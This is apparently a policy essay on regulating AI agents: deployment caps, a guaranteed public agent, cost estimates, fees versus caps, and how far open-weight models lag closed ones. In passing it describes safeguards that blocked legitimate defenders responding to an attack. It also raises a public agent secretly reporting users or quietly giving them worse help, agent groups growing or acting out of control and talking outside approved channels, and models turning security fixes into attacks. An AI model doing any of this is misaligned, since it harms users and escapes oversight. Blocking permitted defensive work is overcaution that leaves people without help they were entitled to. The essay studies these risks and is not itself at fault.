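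Some mass participation also helps people who would otherwise be absent. Schroeder and colleagues accept that agents might help people who lack time or face a language barrier take part in civic life, provided the agents disclose what they are and impersonate nobody. If 10,000 tenants each use an agent to write to a ministry objecting to a change in housing law, the ministry has heard from 10,000 people, however similar their letters look. It can group the letters by argument to save staff time and still report how many people sent them.

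For most uses, the best place for a cap is therefore where agents consume something scarce, such as an official's attention or a limited supply of tickets. People could then run as many agents as they liked on their own data. Large groups that can communicate with each other and reach the internet need separate treatment, because they could do harm before any platform could count their actions. A government could require developers to report any such group above 1,000 agents and to show that they had tested smaller ones first. That threshold should change as developers publish results for groups larger than 16.

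## Guaranteeing everyone a usable agent

Access controls, capability thresholds and deployment caps all limit what people can do with agents. A government can also guarantee that everyone can use an agent of at least a stated quality, a policy called minimum provision. People with the strongest agents keep them, and public money goes to people who would otherwise have a poor agent or none. The government has to decide what the guaranteed agent must be able to do, who supplies it and how to tell whether it helps.

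### The argument from justice

The philosopher John Rawls judged a society's fairness partly by how it distributes primary goods, the things people need whatever they want from life. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper that applies his theory to AI, lists them as basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers of office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

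Universal basic agency would add access to AI agents to this list. As Sharp and colleagues present the argument, an agent is an all-purpose means, since a farmer, a student and a campaigner can each use one for different ends. If justice entitles citizens to all-purpose means, it entitles them to an agent good enough to make a real difference to them. Other people may still have better agents, or more of them.

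Someone could accept Rawls's theory and still reject this conclusion. Income is already a primary good, so a person with a fair income could buy an agent if she wanted one. Many people also do without even a chatbot, which makes it hard to call agents a universal need. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 51% of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026.

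Both objections weaken if employers and public offices start designing their procedures around agents. A person without an agent might then miss out on a job or a benefit and so lose income, which Rawls lists as a primary good. Sharp and colleagues consider universal availability most promising where agents become a gateway to services and opportunities. The case for a guarantee therefore depends on how necessary agents have become, which a government can check one service at a time.

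Sharp and colleagues also observe that societies tolerate large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers. People may consider these differences fair, or they may accept them because advisers' time is scarce and giving everyone a good adviser would be extremely expensive. The second explanation applies much less to agents, because the same software can serve millions of people. Societies do limit some gaps in legal help. Many countries pay for lawyers to represent defendants who face serious criminal charges and cannot afford one, although rich defendants can still hire better lawyers. A government could similarly guarantee people an agent when the stakes are high or the other side is much stronger, without trying to make everyone's agent equal.

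Critics of Rawls object that equal resources do not give people equal lives. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) explains that two people with the same primary goods can differ in well-being if one lives in worse social or political conditions. Giving everyone the same agent has the same limitation, because an agent's value also depends on what its user knows. A guarantee should therefore aim at what people achieve with an agent, which is harder to measure than how many people have one.

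### Who uses agents now

Most surveys cover AI use in general, so they include people who only use chatbots. The few figures specific to agents are much lower. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) gives data on Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work. Fewer than 1% of consumers who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex. The share was about 17% at organisations outside OpenAI, up from almost zero in August 2025. This average could hide a wide gap between large and small firms.

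The tiny minority of consumers who use Codex seem to use it heavily. Codex produced 16.5% of individuals' output tokens across the two products, and 99.8% among OpenAI's own employees. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), the source of these figures, notes that the employees have no limits on how much AI they use and share knowledge about how to use it well. They are hardly typical workers, but the contrast suggests that price, usage limits and a lack of know-how hold back a great deal of use elsewhere.

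AI use in general rises steeply with income. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that in a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 40.2% of households earning under $25,000 had used AI in the past two months, compared with 76.7% of those earning $150,000 or more. Only 4.5% of respondents reported using AI instead of hiring a person, the kind of use that would matter most to someone who can't afford an adviser.

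The income gap also varies by service. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in March and April 2026. The table shows the household incomes of each service's weekly users.

| Group | Under $50,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 24% | 50% |
| Claude users | 6% | 80% |
| Microsoft Copilot users | 15% | 64% |
| ChatGPT users | 17% | 60% |
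| Grok users | 22% | 56% |
| Google Gemini users | 20% | 56% |
| Meta AI users | 32% | 37% |

Meta AI is the only one of the six whose users have lower incomes than the population as a whole. The quality of Meta's free agent may therefore matter more to poorer Americans than the quality of Claude, even if Claude is the stronger model.

Free tiers let people try a service, while paying subscribers get higher usage limits and often a better model. A questionnaire that Epoch AI used in late 2025 listed ChatGPT Plus at about $20 a month and ChatGPT Pro at about $200, and Claude's two paid plans at about $17 and $100. Few people pay for AI subscriptions. Consumer Edge, which analyses card payments, found that between 2.4% and 3.7% of consumers in each income group below $150,000 did so in early 2026, compared with about 5% above that level. These figures exclude subscriptions that employers buy.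 Epoch AI found that people with an employer-paid subscription were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free tiers.

Differences between countries are larger still. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, over half of working-age adults in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. For agents specifically, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked downloads of the tools that connect agents to other software. About half of the downloads were in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population, and about 20% were in Western Europe. The data come from a service used mainly in the West, so the true gap may be smaller, and a download does not prove that an agent ever used the tool.

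Cheaper agents would remove only some of these differences. Claude use per person rises with national income, and the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) suggests several likely reasons besides price, including internet connections, trust in AI and how many people do office work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examined agent use on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that whether current AI could do an occupation's tasks explained more of the variation in use than wages and education together. Even if an agent were free, it would be of limited use to a bricklayer at work, though it could still help her with personal tasks such as disputing a bill.

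### What happened when Kenyan entrepreneurs got an AI assistant

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2026) reports a field experiment in Kenya that provides unusually direct evidence on whether equal access leads to more equal results. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI assistant that only offered advice, so it was a chatbot rather than an agent.

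The researchers recruited 640 owners through an online advertisement that did not mention AI. After three surveys of revenue and profit, they randomly assigned 322 owners to receive the assistant and the other 318 owners to receive links to business training guides. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and worked through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could ask for more detail on any of them. Four more surveys followed, the last ending in early November.

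| Group | Effect on revenue and profit | p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | No detectable effect | 0.32 |
| Owners below the median at the start | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Owners above the median at the start | Possibly over 15% better | 0.09 |

The loss among struggling owners is better established than the gain among successful ones, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The difference between the effects on the two groups is also statistically significant, so the assistant appears to have widened the gap between them.

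Low use cannot explain this, because struggling owners sent the assistant slightly more messages on average than successful owners (18.7 against 15.5). Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. Among struggling owners without the assistant, 41% reported changes that involved discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. David Holtz, one of the researchers, says in an account published by Columbia Business School that generic steps like these could raise costs or reduce revenue without solving the business's underlying problem.

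Discounts and advertising cannot be bad for every business, though. About 55% of successful owners without the assistant also reported using them, a slightly higher share than among struggling owners with it. The harm probably came from choosing them when they did not suit the business. Successful owners with the assistant tended to describe more specific changes, such as new products.

A short lesson did not prevent the losses. The researchers had told participants that the advice might be wrong, encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to follow and shown them how to describe their situation in detail. Holtz believes that users need some expertise of their own and says there is some evidence that human coaches can help.

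Current models might give better advice than GPT-4 did in 2023. An agent would also carry out the advice, which could save a user from doing it badly or make a bad choice more expensive. About 90% of the participants had at least started college, so they were not Kenya's least educated people. The experiment is therefore not enough to predict the effect of an agent guarantee, but it is a good reason for a government to measure results separately for people who start at a disadvantage.

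### Which tasks the minimum should cover

Otis and colleagues contrast their experiment with earlier ones on well-defined tasks, where the AI's suggestions were all helpful or all harmful and the user's judgement mattered less. A guarantee is more likely to narrow gaps if it starts with such tasks. Filling in a benefit form, unlike planning how to rescue a failing shop, has a correct result that the office can check.

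A task belongs in the minimum if people who cannot do it lose something important, many people currently struggle with it and an agent can do it reliably. Applying for benefits, booking medical appointments and comparing energy contracts would probably qualify in most countries. Buying concert tickets would not, because giving everyone an agent would not increase the number of tickets.

Needs differ between countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that early users in poorer countries were more likely to use chatbots mainly for schooling and, to a lesser extent, paid work, while leisure was more common in richer ones. The government of a poorer country might therefore put lessons and job applications ahead of household paperwork. It should also ask people who have never used AI where they need help, because early users are not a good guide to everyone else.

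The guarantee should also state how much use it includes and under what conditions. An agent that works only in English and on a recent phone fails many of the people who need it most. If banks and shops block an agent, it can give advice but not act on it, so a government may need rules on platform access before it spends money on agents.

### Testing the minimum with the people who will use it

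A benchmark run by experts shows what an agent can do with good instructions, but the people entitled to the minimum may give it much worse ones. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) asked 31 people to attempt typical tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. They were generally impressed but had serious difficulties, partly because the agents' abilities did not match the participants' expectations.

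A regulator should test the agent with its intended users and check whether each task ended correctly. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for this check because people in Project Deal did not seem to notice when a weaker agent cost them money. The regulator should also record harmful mistakes, such as submitting an application with false details, separately from tasks the agent failed to finish.

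An agent can have a high average success rate and still serve one group badly. Suppose it succeeds in 89% of tasks for most users but only 49% for the tenth of users who speak a minority language. The overall rate is 85%, which might look acceptable. A test of 385 tasks measures the overall rate to within about 5 percentage points, but if only 38 of those tasks come from the minority group, the estimate for that group could be off by 16 points. The regulator should test each important group with its own large sample and require the agent to meet the minimum for every group.

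Whether the standard should rise over time depends on the task. A fixed success rate is enough for filling in a benefit form, because the form gets no harder when richer people buy better agents. But bargaining gets harder when the other side's agent improves, so the regulator could test the guaranteed agent against the agents companies use and raise the standard when the guaranteed agent's results start to worsen.

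### A public agent, a subsidy or shared infrastructure

| | Public agent | Subsidy for private agents | Shared public infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government provides | One agent for everyone | A voucher for an approved agent | Computing power, open-weight models or connections to public services |
| Main strength | It can cover tasks that earn companies nothing | People can switch supplier | Many suppliers can build on it |
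| Main weakness | A bad agent affects everyone | Prices may rise to absorb the voucher | People may still lack a finished agent |

Sharp and colleagues leave open whether a public agent or a subsidy would work better. They cite proposals for public AI infrastructure, and Taiwan's digital public infrastructure as a precedent for widening access to services. Neither shows how a population fares when everyone receives an agent, so the first government to try this would have to gather much of the evidence itself.

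A subsidy is quicker to start because companies already sell agents. It would also waste little money on people who already pay for one. If 3% of a million recipients would have bought a $20-a-month subscription anyway, about $7 million of the $240 million annual cost would go to them. A larger share would already use a free tier and gain only the improvement in quality. The government would have to approve agents and check that suppliers did not offer voucher holders a worse version.

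Shared infrastructure suits tasks that every agent has to do in the same way. A tax office, for example, can build one safe interface that both public and private agents can use. But shared infrastructure does little to help people who don't know which agent to install. Most countries would probably do best to combine common interfaces to public services, vouchers for approved agents and a simple public agent for people who don't want to choose.

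### What agents for a million people would cost

Suppose a supplier charges $2 per million input tokens, the text given to a model, and $10 per million output tokens, the text it produces. A task that uses one million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $2 + $1 = $3. If a million people each use the agent for ten such tasks a month, the total is 120 million tasks and $360 million a year, or $30 per person per month. These prices are assumptions, and a government should replace them with a supplier's quote for a model that has passed its tests.

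A million tokens sounds like a lot for one errand, but an agent may re-read its whole record before every step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens to the record, an agent that takes n steps reads

5,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. That is about 1.05 million for 20 steps and 4.1 million for 40. Doubling the number of steps therefore raises the cost of input from about $2 to about $8. Some suppliers charge less for text that the model has recently read, which can reduce this considerably.

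The cost also depends on how many people use the agent and how often it fails:

| Assumption | Annual cost for models |
|---|---|
| Everyone completes ten tasks a month | $360 million |
| A quarter of attempts fail, and users retry until they succeed | $480 million |
| 400,000 people take up the offer and complete four tasks a month | $58 million |
| Everyone receives a $20 monthly subscription instead | $240 million |

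The subscription estimate uses the price of Meta's cheaper paid plan for Muse. It is lower than the first estimate, but the plan has usage limits and might not cover ten such tasks a month.

None of these sums includes human support. One support worker per 2,000 users, at $60,000 a year each, would add $30 million. Holtz estimates that the Kenyan assistant cost only a few dollars per participant to run, but the struggling owners who used it ended up worse off, so support may be the wrong place to save money. The government would also have to pay for security, translation, identity checks and compensation when an agent makes a serious mistake. Spending on benefits will also rise if the agent succeeds in helping people claim what they are owed.

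### People who want no agent

The Phoenix Center's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* examines active resistance to AI separately from adoption. A government should do the same, so that it does not respond to distrust of AI with a simpler app, or treat people who cannot afford a phone as having chosen not to use AI.

People who decline an agent should still be able to use every public service by phone, on paper or in person, with the same deadlines. An office can check whether they have this right in practice by comparing waiting times and approval rates for similar applications made with and without agents. If agent users get an answer in five days and everyone else waits 30, people are not free to refuse an agent. The office may also have to reserve some appointments for people who phone, so that agents do not take them all.

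A government could offer human help of equal value to people who decline the agent. At $30 a month, the allowance is worth $360 a year, enough for nine hours with an adviser who costs $40 an hour. Some people might get more from those nine hours than from an agent, and if the programme is meant to expand what people can do, the government has no reason to prefer the agent.

### Dependence on suppliers and on the state

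Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. People with few other resources would rely on the agent most, so a fault or interruption would hurt them most. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a government order, customers could switch to other models, which a population with only one guaranteed agent could not do.

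A government can reduce this risk by approving several suppliers and requiring each to let users take their records and permissions elsewhere. If one of three equal suppliers fails, the other two each need room for 50% more users, so the contracts should require that spare capacity. The suppliers should also run different models, or one fault could still stop all of them. As another safeguard, Sharp and colleagues suggest agents that explain their reasoning and build the user's skills.

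Governments also have a mixed record of running digital services, as Sharp and colleagues acknowledge, so they should start with one task in a few randomly chosen towns and compare the results with those in similar towns that have to wait. The government should publish the results broken down by people's income and education at the start, and stop if the people it most wants to help do worse. Vouchers would spare the government from building an agent, but delivery could still be poor because it would have to approve suppliers and reach people who have never used an agent.

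State influence is the most serious objection to a public agent. The agent's records might show that a user plans to join a protest or appeal against a ministry's decision, and a government could have the agent report her or quietly give her worse help. An independent body should therefore run the agent, and the law should bar other agencies from its records. Auditors could also test for political bias by asking the agent for help with 200 letters in favour of a housing policy and 200 against it. If it completed 95% of the letters in favour and 85% of those against, a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance.

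These protections are only as strong as the courts and auditors that enforce them. Private agents do not remove the problem either, since a government can pressure companies, and companies may steer users for their own reasons. Where citizens have good reason to fear the state, vouchers for foreign or open-weight agents would be safer than a public agent, provided the state cannot see which one they choose.

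## Choosing between the levers and combining them

Rules on access, capability and the number of agents change each other's effects, so a government that sets them separately can solve one problem and make another worse. For example, guaranteed access to an agent helps a user less if the company she is dealing with can run a thousand better ones.

### How one rule changes another

Suppose a strong agent succeeds at a task half the time and a weak one 10% of the time. A wealthy user can run 22 strong agents, while an ordinary user has one weak agent. If attempts are independent, the formula for parallel attempts gives each user these chances of at least one success:

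| Rule | Wealthy user | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% | 10% |
| Weak agents only | 90% | 10% |
| One agent each | 50% | 10% |
| Weak agents only, one each | 10% | 10% |
| A strong agent for everyone, no cap | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| A strong agent for everyone, one each | 50% | 50% |

If the task is breaking into a hospital's network, the higher figure in each row matters most, because the hospital has to withstand the best-equipped attacker. Limiting capability alone hardly helps, since 22 weak agents still succeed 90% of the time. Also limiting the attacker to one agent cuts the success rate to 10%.

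If the task is disputing a hospital bill, the gap between the two users matters more. The same two limits would close it but leave both users with a poor agent. Giving everyone a strong agent and limiting each user to one closes the gap equally well, and each user succeeds half the time. The table probably overstates the effect of having more agents, because copies of an agent tend to fail at the same tasks.

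Limiting how many agents each person can deploy can also create a gap between people with weak agents and people with strong ones. Someone with seven weak agents is about level with someone who has one strong agent, but a limit of one agent each cuts the first person's chance against the second to 10%. A deployment cap therefore needs a minimum standard of agent quality.

Vetting has a similar side effect. If only vetted users can have the strong agent, the chance of success falls from 50% to 10% for an unvetted criminal, but also for an honest user who never applied. The criminal can raise it to 52% by running seven weak agents, while the honest user may decide that seven attempts cost more than the task is worth. Programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak therefore work better if the systems under attack also limit repeated attempts, and if people outside the programmes can hire an approved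 firm.

### A consultation with 200 organisations

Sharing out influence is harder when a rule depends on checking identities. Suppose a city asks for comments on a traffic plan, and 10,000 residents send one submission each while 200 organisations use agents to send 500 each. The city considers a cap of five submissions per identity.

| Rule and response | From residents | From organisations | Organisations' share |
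|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 10,000 | 100,000 | 91% |
| Cap of five | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Cap of five, but each organisation obtains 50 identities | 10,000 | 50,000 | 83% |
| Cap of five, but the identity check excludes 40% of residents | 6,000 | 1,000 | 14% |
| Cap of five, with both failures | 6,000 | 50,000 | 89% |

The cap works very well until organisations can get extra identities. Ten each would match the residents' total. Renting 50 personhood credentials at $15 a month each would cost an organisation $750 a month. A cap of one submission would reduce the organisations' share from 83% to 50%. It wouldn't restrict the residents, who send only one each.

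Excluding 40% of residents takes away 4,000 people's say, a harm that the organisations' share understates because it rises only to 14%. Those excluded are unlikely to be a random sample if the check requires a recent phone or a passport. The city should compare the neighbourhoods and ages of the people who get through with those of its population.

Limiting capability would hardly help here, because an ordinary chatbot can write 500 letters. Reserving the best agents for vetted organisations would make the problem worse.

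Counting submissions also misses most of what makes a consultation useful. An engineer who points out that a bridge cannot carry the diverted lorries may deserve more attention than 10,000 letters of support. A tenants' association with 3,000 members gets the same five submissions as a company that speaks only for its owners. The city should therefore ask organisations whom they represent and report their views separately.

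Even a perfect count would not measure public opinion. If the city has 400,000 residents, only 2.5% of them wrote, and those who did probably care about the plan more than most. A random survey of 1,000 people would estimate opinion to within about three percentage points.

The cap does save reading time. At five minutes each, 110,000 submissions take about 9,200 hours to read, while 11,000 take about 920. Sharp and colleagues expect agents to have both good and bad political effects, because the tools that could overwhelm a consultation could also help a grassroots group draft its own proposal. A city that offers residents a basic agent and caps submissions per person may get some of that benefit without receiving more submissions than it can read.

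### When a fee works better than a cap

The city should not charge people for giving their opinions, but a website could reasonably charge agents for heavy use. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) analysed when a regulator should set a price and when it should fix an amount. The two can achieve the same result if the regulator has perfect information, but they differ when it must set the rule before knowing what compliance will cost. A cap fixes the amount of activity, while a fee fixes the price of each action and lets the amount vary.

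Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²).

He wrote about goods such as clean air, so applying the formula to agents is an inference. Here the good is restraint, meaning actions that agents do not take. C″ is how quickly the cost of further restraint rises as users give up increasingly valuable actions. B″ is how quickly the benefit of further restraint changes, and it is zero or negative because restraint prevents the worst harm first. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. A fee is better if Δ is positive, and a cap is better if it is negative. Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about the cost.

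Suppose a land registry lets agents search its records. On average, the 60,000th search of the day is worth 40 cents to the user, and the value falls by one cent with every further thousand searches. Each search is worth 20 cents more on busy days and 20 cents less on quiet days. Busy and quiet days are equally common, and the registry cannot tell in advance which kind a day will be.

If every search causes 40 cents of harm by slowing the site for others, a 40-cent fee leads users to make only the searches that are worth more than the harm. With the fee, they make 80,000 searches on busy days and 40,000 on quiet ones. A daily cap of 60,000 would turn away 20,000 worthwhile searches on a busy day and admit 20,000 on a quiet day that do more harm than good.

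Now suppose the site is close to its limit, so the harm from one more search rises steadily from nothing at 40,000 searches to 80 cents at 80,000. The fee then lets through far too many searches on busy days. The table shows the average daily loss relative to allowing the ideal number of searches.

| Harm from one more search | Fee of 40 cents | Cap of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40 cents | $0 | $2,000 |
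| Rises from 0 to 80 cents | $2,667 | $667 |

The fee is $2,000 better in the first case and $2,000 worse in the second, as the formula predicts. Caps are best where harm jumps at some point. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, where too few would be a disaster and a price would leave the number uncertain. Other examples are a server that crashes above a certain load and a group of agents that might start to grow by itself above a critical size. A fee is better when each action adds roughly the same harm, such as the cost of serving an extra page well below the site's limit.

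Several other conditions affect the choice:

- Many independent users favour a fee, because those with the least to gain stop first. An equal cap may block one user's valuable searches while another wastes her allowance.
- If demand peaks when the service is most fragile, such as just before a filing deadline, the case for a cap is stronger.
- A fee requires the platform to count every action. A cap of one application per person only requires a yes-or-no check.
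- A fee treats rich and poor users alike only on paper. A free allowance for everyone, with a fee above it, protects light users.

Weitzman also notes that the difference disappears if planners can continually adjust the rule and people respond immediately. A platform can raise its fee within minutes as its servers fill up, so choosing correctly at the start matters less for it than for a legislature. A registry could both charge for heavy use and refuse all further searches once it nears its limit.

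Evidence from climate policy suggests that the choice can matter a great deal. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated that a price on greenhouse gases would yield several times the expected net benefit of a fixed limit. A price might also work better than a limit for harm from agents that builds up slowly, such as machine-written text filling the web, but nobody has made a comparable estimate for agents.

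A government could also let people sell their unused allowances. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, whose abstract gives pollution as an application, finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Trading search allowances may be sensible, since a search puts the same load on a server whoever makes it. But people should not be able to sell their place in a consultation, because one person's opinion is not interchangeable with another's.

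### How long a restriction lasts

Vetting and capability limits prevent misuse only until criminals can get an equally capable agent elsewhere. Open-weight models largely determine how long that takes, because their developers cannot recall them or stop users from removing the safeguards.

Researchers have measured open models' lag behind closed ones in several ways. Epoch AI compares overall scores and puts the average gap since January 2026 at eight points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* lists estimates for particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests hacking on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 nine tests in five fields. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models,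 based its estimate on METR's time horizons, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures how long open models take to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
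| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The lag also depends on when it is measured. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model was available.

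It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from a range of 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI found a widening gap in overall ability. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. It also warns that private testers often run open models through outside providers, whose faults can make the models look worse.

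Progress on one skill doesn't guarantee progress on a harder one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 beat earlier open models at offensive hacking but remained well behind the leading American models. A government planning restrictions on hacking agents could reasonably assume a lag of four to seven months and prepare for either end of the range.

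Most people cannot run the best open models themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that one of them, Kimi K3, is about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight specialised processors. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A lone criminal may therefore have to wait longer than an organised group for the same capabilities, unless he rents access to a hosted copy.

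Weaker models can also be much cheaper. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek didn't get as far on average, and repeated attempts may stall at the same step. But the price difference shows why limits on capability need to be combined with limits on volume, even before open models catch up.

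Governments should agree on vetting criteria before the next strong model appears, because any delay in setting up a vetting programme leaves engineers less time to fix flaws before open models catch up. Engineers who fix 100 flaws a month could fix 400 to 700 in that time, but they would fix 300 fewer if officials spent the first three months negotiating the rules.

Attackers may be able to exploit a software flaw after developers have fixed it but before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks within this window for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

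A cap that a platform applies to each person keeps working after the lag has passed, because it does not depend on which model wrote the application or who developed that model. Vetting and capability limits are better for gaining time, while caps at the point of use are better for harms that will continue indefinitely.

### Different agents in different countries

A restriction can also leave whole countries with weaker agents. Sharp and colleagues suggest that states might sell export versions with deliberately less planning ability or autonomy than the agents sold at home, though they report no case of this. Export controls on chips already exist, and the American order of June 2026 showed that a government can cut foreigners off from a model overnight.

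Suppose the domestic version of an agent succeeds at a task half the time and the export version a quarter of the time. A person abroad could make up for the lower quality by running three export agents, which would have a 58% chance of at least one success if their results were independent. If that person's government limited everyone to one agent, the chance would fall back to 25%. An importing country should therefore check which version it is getting before it copies another country's cap.

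Open-weight models limit how weak an export version can be, because customers have little reason to buy one that is weaker than a free alternative. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers may switch models more readily than most, but the figures suggest that businesses will use foreign models when they are good and cheap.

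Governments may try to block that alternative too. @IT reports that the White House hinted in late July 2026 that it might bar American companies from using Chinese models, and that 235 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. A small country can depend less on such decisions by approving agents from several countries and keeping an open-weight model as a reserve. It would also need hardware to run that model, and chip controls could prevent it from getting any.

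Rules that differ between countries also burden small companies. Sharp and colleagues note that large multinationals can absorb the cost of complying with different privacy laws more easily than smaller competitors can. Countries could reduce compliance costs by accepting each other's safety tests while keeping their own caps on local services.

### Acting early or late

Early in a technology's life, a government knows too little to regulate it well. By the time it knows enough, businesses and users may depend on the technology too much for the government to change it easily. Sharp and colleagues apply this problem, called the Collingridge dilemma, to attempts to reduce inequality between agents.

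A temporary rule can make early action less risky. Suppose a cap costs users $2 million a month in lost work, and operating without it risks $100 million in damage over the next year. Keeping the cap for the year costs $24 million, which is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is above 24%.

Suppose instead that three months of evidence would show whether the danger is real. The government could introduce the cap for three months at a cost of $6 million, and spend another $18 million to extend it only if the evidence showed that the danger was real. If the chance of damage is p, this costs $6 million + p × $18 million on average and avoids p × $100 million in damage, so it is worthwhile if p is above about 7%. The calculation assumes that the cap works completely and that the evidence is conclusive.

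Officials may learn little about a harm while a cap on the number of deployed agents is preventing it. If the possible damage is small and reversible, they could leave some towns or services without the cap and compare them with the rest. For catastrophic harm, they would have to rely on tests in closed environments.

The timing of each decision should also depend on how easily a mistake can be reversed. A registry can change a search fee within a week, so it can wait for evidence or guess. Any decision to restrict a model's release has to come before publication, because the developer cannot take the model back afterwards. A cap can also become hard to remove if companies that benefit from it influence the regulator. An expiry date makes the cap's supporters argue for it again with current evidence.

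### The cost to useful work

Sharp and colleagues warn that capping agents' power could constrain innovation, and that redistributing computing power could take it away from large projects with substantial benefits. They don't estimate how much would be lost. Their warning is a strong objection to broad limits on capability or on the number of agents a laboratory may run, because nobody can count the discoveries they prevent. The objection carries little weight against a cap on consultation responses, because people could still run thousands of agents on their own research.

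Restrictions sometimes block valuable work. @IT reports that when Hugging Face's responders were dealing with an attack, safeguards kept them from using leading closed models, so they turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. The safeguards delayed the defenders without preventing the attack. One case does not show how often this happens, so developers should record the legitimate requests they refuse and ask the users what they did next.

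Unlike caps, fees provide information about the value of work lost when agents are limited. If a researcher pays $500 to run another 100 agents, they are probably worth at least $500 to her. Under a cap, she can only claim that they would be worth that much. Fees understate the value of work by people with little money, so a public fund could cover the fees for promising projects and check later whether the extra agents helped.

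### Matching rules to harms

The table suggests where to start for different harms. Governments have not tested most of these combinations, so each row includes a sign that would show the rule is failing.

| Harm | First lever | Supporting lever | Sign that the rule is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer networks | Access: vet users of the strongest agents | Number: limit attempts on the systems under threat | An open-weight model can do the restricted tasks, or defenders are still waiting for approval |
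| Flooded consultations | Number: cap submissions per person | Access: offer several ways to prove identity | Rented identities get cheaper, or some neighbourhoods stop responding |
| Fake support on social networks | Number: limit accounts per person | Access: require proof of a distinct human | Coordinated accounts pass the check, or real campaigners lose theirs |
| Overloaded websites | Number: charge for use above a free allowance | Number: refuse requests near the site's limit | The site still crashes at busy times, or light users leave |
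| Poor deals for people with weak agents | Capability: guarantee a minimum quality | Access: make platforms admit outside agents | Free agents still get worse prices than paid ones on the same purchases |
| Mistakes with money or medical records | Access: restrict what the agent can enter or change | Capability: test the whole agent before widening its permissions | Errors rise after an update, or people approve actions without reading them |
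| Groups of agents that grow or act out of control | Number: cap connected agents during testing | Capability: repeat the tests with each new model | Agents communicate outside approved channels, or success jumps as the group grows |
| Public services that disadvantage people without agents | Access: provide an agent and keep a human alternative | Number: reserve places for people who apply without one | People without agents wait longer or get more refusals for similar applications |
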